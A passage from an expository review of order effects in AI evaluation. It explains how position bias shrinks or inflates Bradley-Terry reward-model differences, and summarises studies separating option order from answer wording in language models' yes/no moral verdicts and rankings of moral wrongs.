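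Several models chose the sound design in both orders but were less confident and reasoned at greater length when it came second. The difference was clearest for the Opus models and much weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

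## What order effects do to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the order in which two responses are shown, so fitting a reward model with it attributes every win to the text. The harm this does depends largely on how the developers assigned responses to positions.

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added a term for order to the formula. It is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the alternative. A probability of 50% is 0 in log-odds, and 73% is about 1. In the standard formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B are simply the score difference, $d = r_A - r_B$. With the order term $b$, they become

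$$d + b \ \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when A comes second.}$$

A judge with a positive $b$ favours the first response shown, and a judge with a negative $b$ favours the second. When two responses are equally good, a judge with $b = 0.5$ picks the first 62% of the time, and a judge with $b = 2$ picks it 88% of the time.

With the extra term, the model can fit both rates for the annotators who chose A 80% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second. Those rates are 1.39 and 0.41 in log-odds. Half their sum gives the preference for A, $d = 0.90$, and half their difference gives the effect of coming first, $b = 0.49$.

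Sports statisticians call the same position term home advantage, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a standard software package, includes it as an option. Reward models usually omit the term, but some rankings of AI systems include it. *DSArena* (2026) controls for position when it turns users' votes on data analyses into a leaderboard, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a position term for any ranking based on comparisons.

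### Random placement shrinks differences

Suppose that A is truly better by $d = 1$, that $b = 0.5$, and that the order is random. Judges choose A 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second, or 72.0% overall. A developer who ignores order and fits a score difference to that average estimates $d$ as 0.94. With $b = 2$, the two rates are 95.3% and 26.9%, the average is 61.1%, and the estimate falls to 0.45.

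For any $d$ and $b$, the estimate from a large number of labels is

$$\hat d = d + \ln\frac{e^{d} + \cosh b}{1 + e^{d}\cosh b}, \qquad \cosh b = \frac{e^{b} + e^{-b}}{2}.$$

When $d$ is positive and $b$ is not zero, the logarithm is negative, so the estimate is too small but still positive, and the better response still scores higher. Random placement removes the bias towards one response but weakens the signal.

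| True difference | Estimate if b = 0.5 | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 2.74 |

The last column shows that differences of different sizes shrink by different factors. A difference of 0.5 loses more than half its size, while a difference of 4 loses less than a third. The developer therefore can't, in general, undo the damage by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If every difference shrank by the same factor, training with a weaker penalty would produce the same model as before.

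Uneven shrinkage also makes the scores inconsistent. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, with $b = 2$. Fitted separately, each difference is estimated at 0.45, which implies that A leads C by 0.90. Direct comparisons of A and C give 1.05, so no three scores can match all three estimates. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *DIAL* that the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit choices averaged over both orders, even when it fits each order perfectly once $b$ is included. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes averaging a judge's probabilities over the two orders as one way to remove position bias, but this shrinks differences in the same way. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids the shrinkage because $b$ cancels.

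The problem would be worse if position bias varied by topic. Suppose $b$ is close to 0 for factual questions, where one answer is plainly wrong, and close to 2 for moral dilemmas. A difference of 1 between two moral answers would then get less than half the reward of the same difference between two factual answers, and training would change the model's moral answers less.

Shrinkage also increases the number of labels a developer needs. For two responses of nearly equal quality, a developer who ignores order needs almost six times as many labels to detect the difference when $b = 2$ as when there is no position bias. A developer who records the positions and includes $b$ in the model needs only about 2.4 times as many.

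A $b$ of 2 is high but plausible. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people and simulated users ranked replies from four models in random order, and the people showed only a mild position bias. One kind of simulated user ranked the first reply best 44.9% of the time and the last reply best 7.2% of the time, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.8 between the first and last positions. In the analysis by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second of two responses 61.2% of the time, so its $b$ toward the second response must have been at least 0.46, if the same $b$ applied to every pair. The true figure could be much higher, because position bias changes fewer choices when the responses differ in quality.

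A single order term can also miss order effects entirely when a developer pools labels from models with opposite order biases, such as the large and small versions of PaLM 2. For two models with $b = 2$ and $b = -2$, the fitted order term is zero, yet a true difference of 1 still shrinks to 0.45. The developer has to record which model produced each label and fit a separate order term for each model, as Cai and colleagues do, to recover the true difference.

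### Uneven placement adds a bonus

If A always comes first, its log-odds are always $d + b$, and a model without an order term attributes all of $b$ to quality. With $b = 0.5$, a true lead of 1 becomes 1.5. More seriously, a response that is worse by 0.3 appears better by 0.2, and collecting more labels only makes that error look more certain. A response that comes first in a share $q$ of comparisons gains roughly $(2q - 1)b$ when the two responses are about equal and $b$ is small. For $q = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain is about 0.2.

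A reward model is given only the text, so it can carry this bonus over to new responses only if some feature of the text correlates with the slot. This could easily happen if, for example, a team always showed the current model's response on the left and a new model's on the right. If annotators favored the response on the right, the reward model would tend to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, perhaps its length or tone.

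In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, the second response won more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues left the undecided tasks out of training. Among the rest, the second response won 53.3%, or 0.13 in log-odds (splitting the undecided tasks evenly would give 0.10). If $b$ were 0.13 and placement were random, a true difference of 1 would be estimated as 0.996. Even if quality differences hid part of the bias and $b$ were actually 0.3, the estimate would be about 0.98.

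With systematic placement, the same 0.13 is a bonus for every response in the second slot. The later training step can magnify this small bonus. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace how a small, consistent bias in labels passes through a reward model. In the ideal outcome of training, an extra reward of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds that the language model writes the favoured response by $\exp(\Delta r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.13 multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Two responses that the model would have written equally often would then appear in a ratio of roughly 79 to 21.

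Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, demonstrated this kind of amplification with a bias unrelated to order. They added signatures to responses and simulated annotators who favoured names associated with women. The average bias was about 1 in log-odds, so a typical annotator would choose the favoured name 73% of the time between otherwise equal responses. Direct preference optimization raised the share of such names in a small model's output from 50% to 96%. A slot bonus that always went to one style of writing should have a similar effect, though $b = 0.13$ is a far weaker bias than the one they simulated.

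### When the order term can be estimated

To estimate $b$, a developer needs to know which slot each response appeared in, and the placement must vary in a way that separates the effect of slot from the effect of quality. Showing every pair in both orders is sufficient but not necessary.

Cai and colleagues prove exactly what is necessary to separate $b$ from item quality when one judge compares many items. If each item is drawn as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, all the points must be connected. There must also be a closed loop whose steps do not sum to zero, where a step from the item in the first slot to the item in the second counts as +1 and a step the other way counts as −1. The quality differences cancel around such a loop, leaving a nonzero multiple of $b$.

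The smallest loop with a nonzero total is one pair shown in both orders. A loop of three items also works, even if each pair appears in only one order, because three steps of plus or minus 1 cannot add up to zero. For the team that always puts the current model on the left and the new model on the right, every loop alternates between the two sides and adds up to zero. Raising all the new model's scores therefore explains that team's data as well as a bias to the right does.

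Preference datasets for training reward models often contain two responses and one label per prompt, so the comparisons form no loops. A developer can still estimate $b$ if the responses were shown in random order, because the reward model scores every text by the same rule and that rule can't predict which response came first. $b$ then captures any tendency for first responses to win that the scores don't explain. This method fails if the reward model is flexible enough to memorize the winner of each pair.

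When the order of items is randomized, the exact form of the order term may have little effect on the scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fitted one order term for all the features on which a language model compared items, and then a separate term for each feature. The separate terms differed significantly, but using them changed the typical score by only 1% of the spread of scores for its feature.

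A preference for something within the text is harder to separate from quality than a preference for a slot, because a developer can move the same response from one slot to the other. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators share a bias towards a feature of the text, their choices cannot reveal it. Adding any amount to the reward for that feature and subtracting the same amount from everyone's bias leaves every predicted choice the same, so the labels show only how annotators differ from one another. The order of arguments inside a response behaves like a feature of the text. A developer could rewrite the response with its arguments in reverse order and measure how often the choice changes, but would still have to decide whether the preferred order was better.

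### Errors that run through a session

The order term depends only on the slot, so it cannot represent what an annotator saw or chose before. Some sequence effects do little harm. If placement is random, a habit of avoiding the last chosen side acts like a position bias that keeps changing direction. If annotators had this habit as strongly as the workers in the event task studied by Mathur and colleagues, the bias would be about 0.28 in size and would shrink small differences by only about 2%.

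Randomising which side each response appears on does not protect against a sequence effect that favours a kind of content, such as more cautious responses. If the effect lasts for a whole session, the annotator's labels share an error, and a fit that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, modelled dependence between comparisons by the same rater separately, and an order term does not replace that part of the model.

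The loss of information can be large. If labels come in groups of $n$ and the errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ labels are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to annotators who work under the same conditions and give one label each. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels are worth about 48. Those values are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label preferences. But even at 0.02, a session of 100 comparisons would be worth only about 34 independent ones.

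Correlation makes the estimate less precise without moving its average. But if the earlier material pushes most annotators in the same direction, the scores settle on the shifted preference no matter how many people take part.

### Training on biased labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) directly tested what position-biased labels do to a trained model in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The judge was a sentiment classifier with a deliberately added bias. It picked whichever review came first if its estimates of the probability that each review was positive differed by less than 0.5. Its labels agreed with those of a stronger reference model only 63.0% of the time. By default, a fifth of the data had clean labels from the reference model.

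Xia and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. They then scored the results with the reference model.

| Training labels | Average sentiment score | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and clean, mixed | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Mixed, with a correction | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| All clean | 97.5% | 89.9% |

The correction used the clean pairs to measure how the judge's labels changed the training objective, then subtracted that effect from the whole objective. It recovered just over half of the 6.8-point loss in wins.

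Training on the biased labels still worked fairly well, as the arithmetic for random placement predicts. The judge's pairs were two continuations sampled independently from the same model, so neither slot had better reviews on average. If the classifier was always right when it did not default to the first slot, position decided about 74% of its labels. Some of the loss may have come from the classifier being a weaker judge than the reference model, rather than from position. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment does not show how much the figures would vary between runs.

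Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the labels in a public dataset, then trained separate Bradley-Terry reward models on it. The reversals did not depend on presentation order, but when order is random, position bias has the same effect on a given pair as reversing some of its labels. For a true difference of 1, a position bias of $b = 0.5$ is equivalent to reversing about 2% of labels, and $b = 2$ is equivalent to reversing about 26%.

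In Wu's experiment, reversing 16% of labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. A strong position bias could therefore reduce the gap by a similar amount, while a moderate one should have little effect. Accuracy was a poor warning sign because it measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

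Wu also reversed the 30% of labels where the two scores were closest, and this nearly destroyed the signal. Position bias also affects close pairs most. With $b = 2$, it has the same effect as reversing 29% of labels when the responses are almost equal, but only 4% when their true difference is 4. Wu's result overstates the danger of position bias when responses are placed at random, because he reversed every label in the targeted group, which taught the models the opposite preference. With random placement, position bias can at worst make those labels random.

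The closest experiment with human labels is by Kern and colleagues, who varied the order of questions and trained classifiers on the resulting labels. Accuracy on hate speech, averaged over hateful and other tweets, was 70.4% when annotators had answered the hate speech question first and 68.1% when they had answered it second. Classifiers did no better on test labels collected in the same way as their training labels, so the difference may come from noisier labels rather than from classifiers learning a standard specific to one order.

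Position bias can also arise in the reward model itself, after the labels have been collected. The usual reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot favour a position. Some newer ones compare two responses, so they can show position bias whenever they are used. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same test of instruction following, depending on the order of the responses. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model of this kind at first favoured the later response, but its choices moved towards an even split between positions during further training. A model with an even split could still reverse many of its choices when the responses are swapped.

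### What the score of a moral answer measures

A reward model's scores reflect how often a population of annotators makes each choice (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). When the annotators' choices depend on order, that frequency is an average over the orders in which they happened to judge.

In the earlier example, the two answers are to tell a friend at once that her husband is having an affair, or to speak to him first. Three hypothetical groups of annotators compare these answers in random order. Everyone in the first group finds them equally good and picks at random. In the second, half firmly favour telling her and half firmly favour speaking to him. In the third, everyone picks whichever answer comes first. All three groups choose each answer half the time, so the reward model gives the answers equal scores, even though only the first group thinks they are equally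 good.

The order term would detect the last group but would not reveal what those annotators really think. It places $d$ halfway between the two orders because the formula treats both slots the same. People may read the first answer carefully and skim the second, or they may judge properly only once they have something to compare. The choices alone cannot show whether either order produces the better judgment.

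People who label responses may not have settled preferences. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the swap in only 9% of those trials, and some gave reasons that fitted the rejected response. This makes a single label weak evidence of a lasting preference, but it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can forget what they read and still have had good reasons for choosing it.

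Case order effects are a further problem because the average label depends on what else is in the batch. Suppose 60% of annotators normally prefer an answer that approves of diverting the trolley in Switch, but only 40% do so just after judging an answer about Push. If one in ten of the Switch comparisons follows Push, 58% of the labels favour diverting, which gives a score difference of 0.32. If half of them follow Push, the labels split evenly and the difference is zero, even though the answers and the annotators are the same.

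A developer can give the two positions in a comparison equal weight. Preceding cases have no such natural balance, and shuffling them only weights each context by how common it is in the batch. The labels don't determine which judgments the reward model should learn. A developer might prefer judgments of each case on its own, because users will usually ask about one dilemma at a time, or judgments that people make after seeing several related cases, because those might be better informed.

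## Separating option order from answer wording in model verdicts

Researchers often test a model's moral views with a yes/no question, such as whether it approves of diverting the trolley. Position bias can affect the answer because most prompts end with "Answer yes or no", which puts "yes" first. This bias is harder to measure than in comparisons of two written responses, where researchers can swap the order and change nothing else. "Yes" and "no" have opposite meanings, and a model may also be more likely to produce one word than the other regardless of the question.

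### The yes-no bias

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave realistic dilemmas to people and to language models, and had the models predict or advise on a person's decision. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. But when the question is whether to act, "no" also means inaction, so a model that tends to say "no" regardless of the question will seem to prefer doing nothing.

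In a second study, with 490 human participants, Cheung and colleagues varied the phrasing but kept the physical action the same. Unlike the participants, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media gave the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. A model with this bias answers "no" to both "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?", even though the two answers mean opposite choices. According to PsyPost, the bias appeared across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

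*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured the bias in newer models with similar pairs of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both, by 83 to 86 percentage points depending on how the second question was worded. The gap was 48 to 58 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 to 33 for GPT-5.6-Luna.

This is an effect of wording, and option order may or may not contribute to it. Suppose a model answers "no" both to "Do you approve of diverting the trolley? Answer yes or no" and to the same question with "oppose" in place of "approve". It might be doing any of these things:

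- producing the word "no" more readily than "yes", whatever it means
- choosing whichever option comes last
- rejecting whatever the question proposes, in whatever words

A single yes/no question can't separate the effects of option order and answer wording, because "no" is a particular word, the last option and a rejection all at once. Adding the "oppose" question shows that something is wrong, but not which of these three is responsible.

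### Crossing the question with the printed order

Huang used 20 dilemmas about sacrifice, omission, redistribution and assisted dying, 19 of them copied word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. He sent 1.35 million requests to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations when different reasoning settings are counted separately. Every request started a new conversation, so case order could not affect the verdicts. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

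His basic design asks whether the model approves of an act and whether it opposes it, each time with "yes" first and with "no" first. Here are four made-up answer rates:

| Share answering "yes" | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 45% | 65% |
| Do you oppose? | 5% | 25% |
| Total, minus 100 | −50 | −10 |

If a model treats the questions as opposites, its two "yes" rates add up to 100%, whatever its verdict on the act. The rates also add up to 100% if the model answers at random. In the example, the total is 50 points short when "yes" comes first and 10 points short when "no" comes first.

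Averaging −50 and −10, so that both orders count equally, gives −30, which Huang attributes to the answer word. Half the difference between the columns is −20, the part due to position. The two parts add up to −50, the only number a researcher would see if "yes" always came first. Huang divides by 100, giving −0.50 = −0.30 − 0.20, where −0.30 is the pull towards "no" and −0.20 is the pull towards the last option.

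The model leans towards approving of the act, even though it usually answers "no". In both columns, it answers "yes" to the "approve" question 40 points more often than to the "oppose" question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast of any configuration, −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from position. Averaged over the two questions, it therefore answered "yes" less than 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 26% of the time when "yes" came last. These figures come from the 43% of question sets in which Huang's software could read every answer, so they could be wrong if the unreadable answers followed a different pattern.

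### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

The word part is still ambiguous, because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. Huang therefore also had models answer with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which letter stood for yes, and which option came first, making eight versions of each question.

Across the eight versions, the affirmative answer appears equally often under each letter and in each position. Affirming means approving of the act in half the versions and opposing it in the other half. A model without bias should therefore affirm half the time, whatever its opinion. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning affirmed about 71% of the time, or +0.42 on Huang's scale (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). Huang calls this bias "verdict attachment".

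| Configuration | Yes/no contrast | Part due to word | Part due to position | Pull towards affirming (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
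| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

A test that compared only "approve" with "oppose" would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst of the 23 configurations and Luna as one of the best. Luna's bias towards affirming also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, or the phrases "I do" and "I do not".

When Luna answered with the words "yes" and "no", it affirmed only about 48% of the time, so this pull did not show in those answers, though Huang describes it as hidden beneath Luna's near-zero yes/no contrast. A pull away from the word "yes" may have cancelled it, or it may arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a label. The second explanation fits the results for other labels better, because Luna showed almost no pull towards either Chinese word and favoured "I do" over "I do not".

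The result also depends on the pair of questions. In a follow-up on three configurations, Huang dropped "approve" and "oppose" and asked about each course of action directly, as in "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" Luna's contrast with letters shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, which could be due to chance, and it shrank similarly with numbers and with plus and minus signs. The contrasts for the two Claude models grew instead, from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5. These Claude models therefore lean strongly towards "no" on both kinds of question, while Luna's +0.42 applies only to questions about approving and opposing.

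Answering "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" can be consistent, because a person can be neutral, but neutrality does not explain the differences between models. Judging by their graded ratings, Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini on 17, yet their word effects without reasoning were −0.70 and +0.01, respectively. Neutrality is also a poor explanation when the questions are about quitting and staying, since the person has to do one or the other.

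### Position bias that changes direction with the labels

Because the printed order varied with every set of labels, Huang's data also show how far position bias depends on the labels. These are the position effects for three Claude models without reasoning, where a positive number is a pull towards the first option:

| Labels | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
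| A / B | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| 1 / 2 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| + / − | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Chinese yes / no | −0.08 | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| I do / I do not | −0.23 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Haiku 4.5 always leaned towards the last option. Sonnet 5 chose the last option about 61% of the time when the labels were letters, but the first about 58% of the time when they were "I do" and "I do not". The smaller effects may be due to chance, since each estimate is based on at most 18 dilemmas. Still, using position bias measured with letters to correct "I do" or "I do not" answers could make the error worse.

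Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They concluded that biases in how the options were presented had confounded earlier claims about how well models agree with people on moral questions, so those claims could not be upheld.

### Close dilemmas and requested reasoning

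Like position bias in preference labels, these biases matter most in close cases, where the model has no strong opinion. Huang describes this with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta \pm m)/s)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing one course of action, $\theta$ is the model's opinion of it on a scale from −1 to +1, and $m$ is the push from the wording or order. A small $s$ means that the model switches sharply from one answer to the other as its opinion changes. The ratio $m/s$ plays the same role as the order term $b$ in the extended Bradley-Terry formula. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.3, an undecided model chooses the course 73% of the time when the push favours it and 27% of the time when the push is against it. With an opinion of +0.9, the rates are 98% and 88%.

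A small measured bias can therefore mean either that a model is hard to sway or that few of the dilemmas were close for it. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no word effect even though nearly all the dilemmas were close for it, which is fairly good evidence that it is hard to sway. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small yes/no contrast, but only three dilemmas were close for it, so its result is weak evidence of how it would answer harder ones.

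Reasoning reduced the largest contrasts. Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.91 to −0.22 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. But in other models some biases persisted or grew:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6.** At maximum reasoning, the position effect fell from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word effect did not shrink (−0.15 and −0.16).
- **GPT-5.6-Luna.** The yes/no contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while the pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22.
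- **GPT-5.4-mini.** The yes/no contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

The models did not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of requests and Luna on 61%. The improvement in Sonnet 4.6's position effect may also have another cause, because Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the others. He compared identical requests to Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning from June and August 2026, and found that a related measure of order effects had halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the yes/no contrast had not changed.

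### Ratings and free text

Each opinion in Huang's formula comes from the difference between a model's ratings of how acceptable the two courses of action are. Models answered 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the wording, the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". Across versions, these opinions typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, far less than the largest yes/no contrasts.

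Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do, without offering "yes", "no" or letters as options. Two other models then classified each answer. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. For each configuration tested this way, Huang correlated the free-text decisions across dilemmas with the ratings, and with the yes/no answers averaged over the different versions of the question. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases.

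Some disagreements between models persisted when the format changed. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option at +0.99, while the models averaged −0.67. Its explanations supported that option, and it also chose it in free text.

A high correlation shows that a model ranks the dilemmas similarly in both formats, but it would be just as high if one format shifted every verdict by the same amount. Huang also never changed the dilemmas. If the order of facts within a story affected the verdict, it could have done so in every format, and agreement between formats would not reveal the effect.

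### Trolley prompts in reversed order

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had reported that a reasoning model favoured saving the greater number more than GPT-4o did. The original prompt for the Switch dilemma was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer "Yes or No" and give the number of deaths. Himmelreich also reversed the answer order to "No or Yes", ran that version 100 times on each of four OpenAI models, and did the same for the Push dilemma.

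In Switch, reversing the order lowered GPT-4o-mini's "yes" rate from 100% to 88%. The rate stayed at 14% for GPT-4o and 100% for o3-mini, and rose from 86% to 94% for o3, which could be chance. In Push, the two reasoning models hardly changed how often they said "yes" but refused much less often:

| Model (Push) | "Yes or No": yes / no / refused | "No or Yes": yes / no / refused |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5% / 40% / 55% | 6% / 66% / 28% |
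| o3-mini | 2% / 12% / 86% | 2% / 46% / 52% |

The main change in o3-mini's answers was that many refusals became "no". The "yes" rate doesn't show this, whether or not refusals are counted. It shows no order effect when they are included and falls from 14% to 4% when they are left out. A simple preference for the first option does not explain o3's answers, because "No or Yes" produced more "no" in Push but, if anything, more "yes" in Switch. The reversed prompt seems to have made o3 more willing to give its usual answer.

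Changing the question's wording had much larger effects. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o's "yes" rate in Switch rose from 14% to 99%. He concluded that the advisory wording had triggered safety refusals, so the low original rate did not reflect GPT-4o's moral view. The same change raised GPT-4o-mini's "yes" rate in Push from 7% to 92%.

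Reversing only the order of "yes" and "no" cannot separate a preference for a word from a moral verdict. In Switch, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed what the two words meant, so its 100% "yes" rate is poor evidence that it favours diverting the trolley. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original Switch prompt also fell from 30% on 5 March 2026 to 14% nine days later, although the model version and settings were the same. Himmelreich ran the comparisons of order and wording on a single day, so this drift is unlikely to explain their results.

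### Asking for the verdict before or after the explanation

A prompt also sets whether a model writes its verdict or its explanation first. This is different from position bias because the order of the options doesn't change. Language models generate text in sequence, with each piece depending on what came before, so the written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. To test the order of verdict and explanation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 100 of the original posts and four models.

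| Model | Verdicts changed when the explanation came first | Posts with inconsistent verdicts over three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 8.3% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the effect of order, because the right-hand column covers the whole collection, where more than half the verdicts blamed the other person. Those verdicts were the most stable. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the less stable kinds made up a larger share. Repeating the same prompt on those 100 posts would have given a fairer baseline.

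It is also unclear whether the reasoning in the explanation caused the changes. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the verdict first but moved the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. Almost any change to the prompt might therefore have had a similar effect. Writing the explanation first did shift verdicts slightly in one direction, with the share blaming only one side falling from 71.0% to 67.2% in a larger sample that included edited posts.

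The experiment does not show which order gives better verdicts. Writing the explanation first may let a model notice that both people were partly at fault, or it may simply lead to more balanced language and then to a verdict that matches. The experiment also does not test for position bias among the verdict options, because both prompts listed them in the same order, starting with the one that blamed the writer.

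## Models ranking moral wrongs with each pair shown both ways

A model whose verdict on a dilemma changes with presentation order might still have a stable view of which wrongs are worse, if only its close calls change. Checking this takes many overlapping comparisons. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two wrongs, showed every pair in both orders, and tested whether the choices fitted any ranking.

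The wrongs were one-sentence stories in which someone violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people weigh in moral judgments. Wasson and colleagues used an online panel's ratings to group the stories into six blocks, from most to least serious. Each block has one story per principle, which makes 21 pairs per block. The researchers labeled the two stories in each pair Situation 1 and Situation 2 and asked the model for only the number of the morally worse one.

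Wasson and colleagues needed only one query per choice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number) before it writes anything, so they could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly. They state that an identical prompt returns identical values. If so, a difference between the two orders cannot come from the random variation between repeated answers that complicates experiments such as the kidney studies. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 choice sets, each with 21 probabilities.

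### Three tests for a ranking

In three stories from the fourth block, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, someone cheats strangers at cards, and a teenager ignores her parents' curfew. If a model judges the squirrel case worse than the cheating, and the cheating worse than the broken curfew, then to rank all three consistently it must also judge the squirrel case worse than the broken curfew. Decision theorists call this property transitivity. If the model instead judges the broken curfew worse than the squirrel case, its choices form a cycle and can't be ordered from worst to least bad.

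Because the models' choices are probabilities, Wasson and colleagues used three versions of the requirement:

- **One ranking, loosely followed.** There is a ranking such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time.
- **One ranking, firmly followed.** The same, but at least nine times in ten.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model chooses as if it drew one ranking at random from a fixed collection for each question and then followed it.

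A model can pass the loose test and fail the mixture test. Suppose it always picks the squirrel over the cards and the cards over the curfew, but picks the squirrel over the curfew only half the time. Half is enough for the loose test. But every ranking in the mixture would have to put the squirrel above the cards and the cards above the curfew, so the model would have to pick the squirrel over the curfew every time. A model can also fail the loose test and pass the mixture test. Probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40% for the same three choices fail the loose test because the more frequent picks form a circle, yet a mixture of four rankings can produce them exactly.

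| Choice sets passed, out of 12 | One ranking, loosely | One ranking, firmly | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If each of the 21 pairs were decided by a coin toss, the choices would form a transitive ranking only 0.24% of the time (5,040 of 2,097,152 possible outcomes). The models' choices therefore had considerable structure, but it was rarely firm except in GPT-5.2.

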